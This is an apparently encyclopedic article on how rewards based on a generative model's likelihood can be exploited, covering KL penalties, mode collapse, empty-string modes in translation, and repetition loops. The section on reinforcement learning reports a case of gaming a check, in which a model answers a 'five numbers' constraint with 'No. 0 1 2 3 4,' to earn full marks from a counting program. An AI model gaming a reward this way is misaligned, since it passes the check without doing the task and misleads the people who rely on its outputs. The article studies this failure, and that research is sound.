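# Exploitability of rewards defined as likelihood under a generative model

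## What it means to reward likelihood

A likelihood reward gives a training or search procedure a higher score for outputs that are more probable under a generative model. The model learns these probabilities from a large collection of examples, such as sentences for a language model or pictures for an image model. The appeal is mostly practical, because any language model already computes probabilities when it generates text, while human judges are slow and expensive, and a separate reward model must first learn from human ratings.

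Probability, however, measures how common something is, which need not match how good it is. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, observes that no term in a language model's training objective refers to the world, so a high probability marks a passage as usual, whether or not it is correct. This is less of a problem for everyday text, because garbled or off-topic sentences tend to be improbable. But an optimiser moves away from everyday text towards whatever scores highest, and outputs near the top can be worthless, such as empty strings, repeated phrases or flat images.

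### Tokens and scores

Language models work on tokens, units of text that may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. To write, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the step until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

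log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The sum score adds the log-probabilities of a text's tokens, and the average score divides that sum by the number of tokens, T. The two can rank the same texts in opposite orders. For example, a ten-token reply in which every token has probability 0.5 has a better sum than a hundred-token reply in which every token has probability 0.8 (−6.9 against −22.3), but a worse average (−0.69 against −0.22). Since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trace the shrinking answers in their own training runs to this effect. Averaging removes the penalty for length, but it lets a long text dilute a few improbable tokens with many predictable ones.

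### Reinforcement learning and its usual safeguard

In reinforcement learning, a policy produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that high-reward outputs become more probable. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. The formal goal is to maximize expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible outputs, weighted by how often the policy produces them.

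The reward is a proxy for what developers want, and reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward while departing from that goal. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve likelihood. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that it could answer well, then added the condition that the reply contain exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". A program that counts numbers gives this reply full marks, but judges who had rated the unconstrained answer 9.33 out of 10 rated this one 2.00.

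The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. Developers keep a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before training, and charge the policy for moving away from it. If q is the policy and p the reference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that are rarer under the reference. Training then maximises

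expected reward − β · KL(q‖p)

where β sets the strength of the charge. In practice β is often tiny. Yoon and colleagues used 0.001, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe as a common value. They also work out how little it restrains. If two outputs are equally probable under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy at β = 0.001 produces the better-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as often. Some recent methods drop the penalty altogether.

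### Which outputs, and whose probabilities

Likelihood rewards differ in what they score and which model supplies the probabilities, and these two choices determine what an optimiser can exploit.

The simplest design scores the policy's own text with a frozen scorer, a model whose parameters stay fixed during training, so the policy can affect the score only by changing the text. Yoon and colleagues use this design to fix the failure with the five numbers. Alongside the automatic check, they measure how probable a reply is, given only the request, under the model from before reinforcement learning.

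In other designs, the policy scores its own text. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) lists the formulas in use, including the average log-probability of the generated tokens, the product of their probabilities, and self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. All of them reward confidence. Because the scorer changes with every update, the policy can raise its reward either by writing different text or by becoming more certain of the text it already writes.

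Sometimes the scored text comes from a dataset. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) have the policy write a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes an answer, and reward the policy with the log-probability of a known reference answer given that reasoning. They distinguish this from confidence rewards, which need no correct answer. The policy cannot replace the reference answer with an easier text, but it can change the reasoning, and it can also change the probabilities because in their set-up it is the scorer as well.

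The policy can also write the generative model that determines its reward. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes a probabilistic program, which is a statistical model in code, and the reward is the likelihood that the program reports for fixed data. A badly formed program can report values that do not belong to any proper probability distribution over possible data, in which case a high value need not mean a good fit.

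Finally, the reward can score an agent's observations. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trains agents that continually fit a density model to their observations and earn reward when new observations are probable under it. Such an agent can raise its score by changing its surroundings or by choosing where to be. The agents learned to play Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling, with no reward for either task. Observations are often continuous, so their likelihood is a probability density, which can exceed 1, and the log-likelihood can therefore be positive.

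### The mode and the typical set

A model's most probable output can be bad even when its random samples are good. A coin shows how the two can differ. Aboulalaâ uses one that lands heads 90% of the time. Flipping it 100 times amounts to sampling from a miniature language model with two tokens and a fixed length.

The mode, the single most probable sequence, is 100 heads. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 0.00003, and its average log-probability is log 0.9 = −0.105. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable. There are, however, some 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for 13% of all runs. A run of 100 flips will therefore almost never be the mode. It will usually have around ten tails and an average log-probability close to

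0.9 · log 0.9 + 0.1 · log 0.1 = −0.325

About 94% of runs contain between 5 and 15 tails, which puts their averages between −0.22 and −0.43. The mode, at −0.105, is well above that range.

The entropy of one flip, meaning its average surprise, is 0.325. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) defines the typical set in general as the sequences whose average log-probability is within a small margin ε of minus the entropy. For long enough sequences, this set holds at least 1 − ε of the total probability. Ordinary sampling from a language model also draws overwhelmingly from the typical set, as *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains, so good samples are evidence about that set but provide very little evidence about the mode.

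*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) argues that even a model with no errors can have a bad mode. Imagine a source of text that produces the same copyright notice one time in a thousand and otherwise produces one of a trillion equally likely articles. A perfect model of this source writes a sensible article 99.9% of the time, but its mode is the copyright notice, which is about a billion times more probable than any single article. Boilerplate with a fixed wording can be the mode even when it is rare, because the probability of good writing is divided among so many possible texts.

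### Where an unlimited optimiser ends up

If the optimiser is perfect and the policy can represent any distribution, the optimal policy without a penalty gives probability 1 to the highest-scoring output. (If several outputs tie, it can divide its probability among them.) This is because expected reward is a weighted average, which is largest when all the weight is on the largest reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this result for an arbitrary reward. With a sum score from a frozen model p, the highest-scoring output is the mode of p, so the coin policy produces 100 heads every time. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to single tokens, where the optimum in any context is always to pick the scorer's most probable next token.

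A KL penalty changes the answer. Written out, the objective is the average over q of

r(x) − β · [log q(x) − log p(x)]

Collecting the terms turns this into −β times the KL divergence between q and a distribution proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), plus a constant. A divergence is smallest when its two arguments coincide, so the optimal policy is

q*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential term is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. For a likelihood reward whose scorer is also the reference, r(x) = log p(x), and the formula becomes

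q*(x) ∝ p(x)^(1+1/β)

In Bayesian terms, the prior serves as its own evidence. At β = 1 the optimum is proportional to p², which counts the model's probabilities twice and adds no new information. If a different model s does the scoring, the optimum is proportional to p · s^(1/β), which at least combines two sources of information.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) derive the same family of powers and note that the distribution concentrates on the mode as the exponent grows. Raising p to such a power sharpens it, moving probability from less likely outputs to those that were already likely. Because the coin's flips are independent, sharpening the sequence is the same as sharpening each flip. With β = 1, the odds of heads rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the probability of heads rises from 90% to 98.8%. With β = 0.1, the exponent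 is 11, and tails comes up about three times in a hundred billion flips. In text, the choice of one token changes the probabilities of later ones, so sharpening each token separately gives a different distribution from sharpening whole texts.

For the source with the copyright notice, the penalty helps only if it is strong. At β = 1, the notice rises from 0.1% of outputs to 99.9999%. Its share falls to half only when β reaches 3, where the trillion articles together make up the other half.

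When the policy scores itself, the reward is log q(x), and its average over the policy's own outputs is minus the policy's entropy. Entropy has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the output is certain, so any constant output is optimal, whether it is 100 heads, 100 tails, or one fixed mix of both. The reward does not distinguish between these outputs, so which one the policy settles on depends heavily on where it starts. He et al. find that rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial distribution.

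A KL penalty breaks the tie, but it does less work than it does with a frozen scorer. Split the reward as log q(x) = log p(x) + [log q(x) − log p(x)]. Averaged over q, the bracket is KL(q‖p) itself. Self-scoring thus pays the policy for the very movement that the penalty charges for, and the whole objective comes to

average of log p(x) − (β − 1) · KL(q‖p)

One unit of β has cancelled, which leaves a penalty coefficient of β − 1. When β > 1, replacing β with β − 1 in the earlier formula gives an optimum proportional to p^(β/(β−1)). When β = 1, no penalty remains and the optimum is the mode of the reference model. When β < 1, the remaining term rewards distance from the reference, and the best policy is again to always produce the same output. A constant output x earns β · log p(x), so the best one is still the mode.

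| Optimal policy | β, frozen scorer | β, policy scores itself | Heads per flip | Chance of 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p^1.1 | 10 | 11 | 91.8% | 0.0002 |
| p² | 1 | 2 | 98.8% | 0.29 |
| p^11 | 0.1 | 1.1 | over 99.99999999% | over 0.99999999 |
| mode of p | 0 | above 0, up to 1 | 100% | 1 |

All of this holds for sum scores, but many of the rewards in use are averages, which follow different formulas. If every output has the same length T and the KL penalty still adds up over the whole sequence, averaging divides the reward by T, and the exponent with a frozen scorer becomes 1 + 1/(βT). For 100 flips and β = 1, the exponent is 1.01, which raises the probability of heads only to 90.2%. At the more realistic β = 0.001, it is again 11. The self-scoring threshold likewise moves from 1 to 1/T. When lengths vary, each output has its own exponent, so short texts are sharpened more than long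 ones and the optimum is no longer a power of p. Without a penalty, the optimum is the text with the highest average score, which need not be the mode.

These formulas also describe the endpoints of optimization, and a real run may stop far short of them. Mittal and colleagues argue that some search methods look safe because, with limited computation, they improve the answers a little but never get near the optimum of their objective. Reinforcement learning gets closer to that optimum.

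### Mode collapse and degenerate output

The word "degenerate" causes some confusion here because it has two meanings. When Korbak and colleagues write that pure reward maximisation ends in a degenerate distribution, they mean that all the probability sits on one point, or on a few tied ones. This loss of diversity is called mode collapse. A degenerate output is a text with high likelihood and little or no value, and either problem can occur without the other.

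Korbak and colleagues state that collapse does not depend on a faulty reward. Even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would always produce the single best text. How much this matters depends on the task. They grant that for a translation one may want only the best version, but add that a full distribution allows the model's uncertainty to be measured and that the most probable output is often poor. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses training on a simple valid-or-invalid reward and predicts that a small β can drive a policy towards ever fewer outputs, all of them valid. A policy could just as well keep its variety and lose quality, producing thousands of different texts that each repeat a different phrase to the end.

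The KL penalty only partly remedies collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising expected reward itself, and the penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the penalty a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimal policy, but this claim concerns the spread of the distribution, not the quality of the outputs.

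The penalty is even weaker with likelihood rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues show that for an ordinary reward, some value of β makes a rare output with a higher reward exactly as probable as a common output with a lower one. Tuning β can therefore make the policy produce good but unusual answers. If the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, the rarer output always has the lower reward, so every positive β widens the gap in probability between the two. This may do no harm, and can even help, when a prompt's most probable answer is correct. For the source with the copyright notice, the policy loses both variety and value.

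## Searching for the most probable output

The source with the copyright notice was invented, but the modes of real models can be just as useless. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, computed the exact mode of a translation model for each of 2,169 English news sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable German translation was the empty string. With the usual search method, the same model translated well by ordinary standards and never returned an empty string.

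### How exact search works

The usual method is beam search, which builds translations from left to right. At each step it extends every partial translation it has kept by every token in the vocabulary, then keeps only the n most probable results, where n is the beam size (n = 1 is called greedy search). Beam search is fast, but it can discard the beginning of the most probable translation. Scoring every translation is impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe.

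Because extra tokens only lower the sum score, a partial translation that already scores below some complete translation cannot be the beginning of the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne's search uses this as follows:

1. Beam search supplies a complete translation. Its score is the first bound, since the mode must score at least as high.
2. The exact search starts from nothing and proceeds depth-first, which means that it follows one continuation to its end before trying the next.
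3. At every point it tries the end token first. This gives a complete translation at once, and if the score beats the bound, it becomes the new bound.
4. It then tries every other token. If the extended translation scores below the bound, the search abandons it together with everything that could follow it. Otherwise it continues from there in the same way.
5. When nothing is left to try, the translation that set the final bound is the mode.

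This search can finish because different partial translations of the same length exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. At most 1,250 partial translations of any given length can therefore reach a bound of 0.0008, and if the bound rises to 0.01, at most 100 can. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) cites later work in which the search usually found a translation model's mode after visiting fewer than a million partial outputs.

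Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that finding the mode is NP-hard, so no known method is this fast in every case. Their proof constructs a model that writes m random bits and then checks whether they solve a logic puzzle. The model ends the text if they do and otherwise adds one more random symbol, which halves the output's probability. Finding the mode therefore means solving the puzzle. Stahlberg and Byrne's pruning rule doesn't help here, because each of the 2ᵐ bit strings has probability 2⁻ᵐ and no complete output has a higher one, so the rule discards none of the strings. The problem remains NP-hard when the search covers only outputs of one prescribed length.

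### Better search, worse translations

Stahlberg and Byrne compared the three kinds of search on the same model. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Search | Sentences where it misses the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam size 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. Exact search found empty modes most often for long sentences, including almost all those above 40 tokens. An older recurrent model had empty modes for 47.7% of sentences and a convolutional one for 41.2%. A larger Transformer, which also had the best BLEU score under beam search, had them for 25.8%, so better models may have fewer empty modes.

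Beam search hid this because it drops the empty string too early. An empty translation is an end token in first position. If that token has a probability of 1%, ten more probable first words push it out of a beam of ten. The surviving translations lose probability with every word and may end up far less probable than the empty string, but the search has already dropped it. Yoshida points out that a program could easily keep it. The model computes the end token's probability at every step, so even greedy search could record each possible stopping point without extra model computation. Programmers leave this out because nobody wants the outputs it would find.

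The problem becomes visible with a wider beam. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) used a beam of 512 and got empty translations for about half of the sentences they translated between German and English. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) still lists empty outputs as a risk of larger beams, along with repeated phrases and copies of the input.

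### Why the empty string scores so well

Suppose that 1% of the training pairs have an empty translation by mistake. A model that fits the data well gives the empty string a probability of about 0.01. A good 20-token translation in which every token has probability 0.7 gets 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is about a twelfth as large. The empty string therefore ranks above the good translation, for the same reason that the copyright notice ranks high.

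Such errors occur in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings used to train many translation systems. Yoshida found that 0.39% of its 1.9 million German–English pairs have German text and an empty English side. The empty string is the most common English "text" in the collection. If a model reproduces that rate, the empty string is more probable than any single translation of a sentence that has more than 256 equally good translations. Eight choices between two wordings are enough to produce 256.

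However, Shi and colleagues had removed every empty pair before training, so noise in the data is not the full explanation. They identify two other causes. One is label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to give wrong tokens a little probability. In their German–English model, it lowered the average probability of a correct token from about 0.67 to 0.60, which lowers the log-probability of a 20-word translation from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty string scores −8.94 without smoothing and −9.41 with it, so smoothing is enough to make the empty string more probable than the translation. But 43% of translations were empty even without smoothing. At these average probabilities, a translation of more than about 22 tokens scores lower than the empty string with or without smoothing.

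The other cause is the end token. Because the same token ends sentences of every length, the model assigns it some probability even in first position, where it never occurred in training. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving each sentence length its own end token. The log-probability of an empty German–English translation fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

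Yoshida sees the model's behaviour as a reasonable inference from flawed data. Europarl also contains translations that break off early, such as a full German clause rendered as "And". Someone who had seen these would not be very confident that no translation will ever be empty. Yoshida accepts that, strictly speaking, a model is wrong to give empty outputs any probability after training on data without them. This explanation also fits the success of the separate end tokens, which make it harder for a model to generalise from one stopping point to another.

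### The modes of larger language models

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel applied exact search to much larger models. They used LLaMA, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with LLaMA, 16.0% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Fine-tuning on complete answers evidently helps, but some of the non-empty modes were also bad answers. For 46 of the prompts, Alpaca's mode was the placeholder `<nooutput>`, which appears only 28 times in Alpaca's 52,000 training examples, according to Yoshida's thesis. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. When Yoshida blocked LLaMA's empty output and searched again, 17.2% of the modes were `\end{code}`, a fragment of typesetting code.

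Yoshida and colleagues attribute these cases to what they call low-entropy distractors, bad outputs that come in very few forms, like the copyright notice. They calculate how much noise it takes for a bad output to become the mode, assuming the noise consists of ten equally likely bad outputs. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, noise must make up a third of the data. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, in which case a noise rate of 8 in 10³⁰ is enough, and no realistic amount of data cleaning could get the rate that low.

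The account predicts that open-ended requests should have worse modes than requests with one right answer, and the searches support this. When Alpaca is asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its mode reproduces the first 151 tokens of the preamble. Its mode is empty when it is asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, even though a good answer could be much shorter than 151 tokens. In a Chinese–English translation model, empty outputs became less probable as the source sentences grew longer, but they were the mode more often because the probability of any single good translation fell faster. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) also reports that bad modes affect translation but not the correction of grammatical errors, where there are usually few acceptable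 answers.

The models can also be at fault. Yoshida fine-tuned a smaller model to finish five-sentence stories, and its most probable output was empty for 28.7% of them, even though the fine-tuning data were clean. Yoshida calls this definite model error and suspects that the model retained some of its earlier behavior about when to stop.

### Conditioning on an attribute

One remedy is to search for the most probable output among those with some desired property, such as a suitable length. For an attribute a, Bayes' rule gives

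log p(y | a) = log p(y) + log p(a | y) − log p(a)

The last term is the same for every output y, so it does not affect the search. When the attribute is an exact length, the middle term is zero for outputs of that length and minus infinity for all others, so the task is to find the most probable output of that length.

Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, but many of the resulting modes were still far too short. Requiring the exact length of the human translation worked better. On the 48% of sentences in this test, exact search then reached a BLEU score of 37.9, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. They also tried dividing each translation's score by its length. An extra token can raise this average, which invalidates the original pruning rule, so they had to keep a separate bound for each length. Dividing by length fixed the short translations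 and gave a BLEU score of 36.4, although average scores cause other problems in open-ended text.

Yoshida and colleagues examined length-conditional modes, the most probable outputs of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the model's most probable translation is the empty string, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 12-token translation is "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. This is a good translation, although the empty string is about five times as probable. Among ten randomly chosen sentences with empty modes, eight had grammatical 12-token modes, even though 12 tokens were too few for the full content. In the story model, all 30 randomly sampled length-conditional modes were grammatical and relevant.

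These exact searches stop at 12 tokens because fixing the length lets the search prune much less. For longer translations, the researchers used a beam search guided by a classifier, which estimates from a partial output how likely the finished text is to have the target length. They compared it with a beam search that forbids the end token until the target length and then forces it. With a beam of five and the human translation's length as the target, the guided search found the more probable output for 62.5% of sentences and the forced search for 26.4%. The guided search also scored higher on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality (63.9 against 59.9), and nearly the same on BLEU. In practice, a translation system would have to predict the right length, since it would have no human translation to take it from.

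For LLaMA, length alone could not exclude copied prompts and stray code, so the researchers trained a classifier on quality labels from a separate reward model. Human raters preferred the classifier-guided outputs to those of ordinary beam search in 55.0% of comparisons and preferred the beam search outputs in 30.5%. This improvement depends on a separately trained reward model, which a likelihood reward is meant to make unnecessary. The search was also approximate, so the results don't establish whether the exact mode under this classifier would be good.

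### Whether to look for the mode at all

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that searching for the mode, known as MAP decoding, is the wrong goal even when the model's distribution is sound. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On text like the training data, the distinct samples covered between 16% and 58% of the probability on average. On new text in the Sinhala and Nepali pairs, they covered less than 1%. Between 3% and 33% of sentences, depending on the language and the text, had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those sentences averaged only 1.2 empty translations per thousand samples. The samples also matched human translations fairly well in length and vocabulary, while beam search produced shorter translations. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode holds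 so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary, and that its faults are weak evidence about the model.

The proposed alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples, measures how similar each one is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. An occasional empty string does no harm, because it resembles none of the other samples. With 30 samples, this method averaged 30.2 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, against 29.4 for beam search and 25.9 for a single sample. On new text its lead over beam search shrank to 0.2 points, and for German and English it scored lower, at 34.4 against 37.1. The comparison somewhat favours the method, since METEOR was used both to choose the translations and to grade them.

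Yoshida agrees that a bad mode does not prove that the model is bad, but disputes the explanation that low probability makes a mode arbitrary. If it did, the length-conditional modes should be arbitrary too, but the 12-token translation of the Thai headline is good despite having a probability of only 7 in 100,000. This is a strong reply for short outputs, though nobody has tested it with exact search on outputs as long as an ordinary paragraph.

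Yoshida and colleagues also describe a case where searching for the mode works better than sampling. If each word in a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelled, samples from a perfect model contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong and the probability of misspelled stories is spread over many different versions.

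The disagreement therefore depends partly on the task. Eikema and Aziz note that searching for the mode is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding in which the similarity measure is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. This measure makes sense when only one answer is right, but not for translation. Neither side defends the unconditional mode, which is what a reward based on the sum score favours. Both remedies need something that the likelihood alone does not provide, a similarity measure in one case and an attribute to condition on in the other.

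### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an exact mode search on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest work uses beam search, which is weaker. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger beams either reduce the accuracy of several reasoning models or leave it about the same. For DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, accuracy drops sharply once the beam size exceeds two.

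*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested Qwen and Olmo models of up to about 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Changing the settings of a search or sampling method almost always produced more probable answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Across different questions in a set of mathematics problems, answers to which a model assigned higher probability were much more often correct. But probability was a poor guide to correctness among several answers to the same question, which is the comparison an optimiser makes. The searches used at most three beams or the best of 32 samples, and the beam search adjusted scores for length, so the results do not identify the models' most probable outputs.

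There are reasons to expect both better and worse modes in current models. Yoshida considers a request for a sonnet. If each of its roughly 100 words carries one bit of choice, there are 2¹⁰⁰ good sonnets, and a short refusal needs a probability of only about 1 in 10³⁰ to be more likely than each of them. But the outputs of models trained on human feedback vary less than this assumes. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for the same sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the replies began with "Upon".

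Long answers make the mode harder to find, but a single step of the model can sometimes show that a long answer is not the mode. A 1,000-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. If the end token has a higher probability than that in first position, the empty answer is more probable, so the long answer is not the mode.

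## Repetition loops in open-ended text

Exact search is impractical for most long texts, so programs generate them with greedy search, beam search or random sampling. On open-ended tasks, where many continuations are acceptable, greedy and beam search tend to get stuck in repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters, continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens. They counted an output as a loop if it ended in at least three repeats of the same phrase. Greedy search looped 73.7% of the time and beam search with a width of 16 looped 28.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the human originals and 0.2% for random samples. Given a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search with a width of 32 began a sentence about a scientific study and then repeated the name of a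 Mexican university over and over.

The greedy text was also much more probable than human writing. Its score averaged about −0.4 per token, which corresponds to a probability of 67%, compared with −2.5, or 8%, for human text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, found similar repetition in a model trained on Wikipedia articles. In its greedy continuations, 43% of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. These models are old, but newer ones still loop for related reasons.

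### How a loop reinforces itself

Holtzman and colleagues noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. For example, they compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", which already contains the full sentence.

The full experiment used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. It repeated each one 100 times and recorded the probability that a 750-million-parameter model gave to every word in every copy. In the second copy, more than 90% of the words were more probable than in the first. With further copies the probabilities kept rising, then levelled off. The share of words that were the model's top choice rose in the same way. The random strings also showed the effect, so it doesn't depend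 on the model having seen the phrase in training. But the probabilities rose faster for real sentences, which were more probable to begin with.

Greedy search always picks the most probable next word, so it tends to produce a probable sentence. Once that sentence is in the context, its words become more probable whenever its opening recurs. If the opening does recur, the search copies the rest, and the second copy makes a third more likely. After a few rounds, every word of the sentence is the most probable choice at its position, so the search keeps repeating the sentence.

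Random sampling can leave a loop at any point, although it may take a while. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculate the chance that a loop lasts for m more copies by multiplying the chances of completing each one. If every copy has a 99% chance, the loop lasts for 100 more copies 37% of the time. But most programs don't sample from the full distribution. Many use top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced to avoid both loops and gibberish. It samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is at least p. With p = 0.9, once a looping token reaches a probability of 0.9, the program has to choose it.

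Chen and Wang call a position locked when top-p sampling leaves only one token to choose. They tested eleven open models on sentences, list items and lines of code repeated up to 200 times. With p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of these loops were locked throughout the last ten copies, while none were locked under full sampling. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 first sharpens each next-token distribution, so a probability of 0.823 is then enough to lock a position.

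### Copying circuits and training data

Part of the cause is a circuit that copies text from the context using two attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. The first head marks each token with the one before it, so C is marked as following B. The second head, called an induction head, uses the latest B to find the token with that mark and makes C more probable as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes this circuit in small models and presents evidence that induction heads also help large models learn from examples in their context. In a loop, every copy adds another match, which would explain why the probability of another copy keeps climbing.

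The evidence is strongest for small models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), disabling induction heads in a small attention-only model weakens its ability to learn from context, while the mechanism in larger models is more complex. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found two parallel mechanisms behind repetition, only one of which copies from context in this way. Some individual neurons also respond to repetition, and some of these seem to amplify the signal from induction heads. But *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the positions of these neurons and induction heads in three models, and found that they lined up in Gemma-2B but showed no strong match in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B.

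Researchers also disagree about the role of training data. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and in the output. The researchers greatly reduced loops by blocking some of the model's attention to repeated words during training. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) shows that data can't be the whole explanation. Starting from random pairs of tokens, Vera Zúñiga repeatedly added the most probable next token while showing the model only the last two. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token from 43% of the starting pairs, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, although both are Transformers of similar size trained on the same dataset. The test is very artificial, and Vera Zúñiga notes that nine tokens of preceding text can change the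 result.

### The likelihood trap

Loops are the extreme case of a more general problem that Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) named the likelihood trap in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 words of web articles and collected continuations of exactly 30 tokens, with log-probabilities ranging from very low to very high. A pool of 146 crowdworkers then rated 100 of the continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

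Ratings rose with likelihood up to a log-probability of −58.09, or −1.94 per token, then fell. Among the paper's example continuations of an article about the Atlanta Falcons, the least probable is gibberish, a reasonable one about the team's players has a log-probability of −74, and one that starts copying the prompt has a log-probability of −14. Every continuation has 30 tokens, so length can't explain the decline, and total and per-token log-probability would rank the texts identically.

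Fewer than 0.5% of random samples scored above the turning point, so someone who looked only at samples would see quality rise with likelihood and might conclude that likelihood is a good reward. An optimiser would then push outputs into the small region above that point, where quality falls as likelihood rises. The figure of −58.09 comes from 100 texts and applies only to this model and this length. Zhang and colleagues also found that typical likelihoods vary considerably between prompts.

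Selective sampling was meant to use the turning point as a safeguard. It discarded every text with a log-probability above −58.09 and favoured the more probable ones among the rest. It did worse than all the other sampling methods compared. A single cutoff was too strict for some prompts and had almost no effect on others. Likelihood also did not capture some differences in quality, since raters clearly preferred samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to ordinary samples with the same total log-probability.

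*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* offers an explanation based on information theory. The information in a text is its negative log-probability, so a predictable text tells the reader little and a very surprising one is hard to follow. The paper proposes that people perceive text as human-like when its information is close to the entropy, the average information of texts from the same source. To test this, the researchers collected ratings of stories and news summaries that were written by people or generated with several search and sampling methods. Texts whose information was within one standard deviation of the model's entropy received significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range, and badly rated texts mostly contained too little information. The pattern also held per token.

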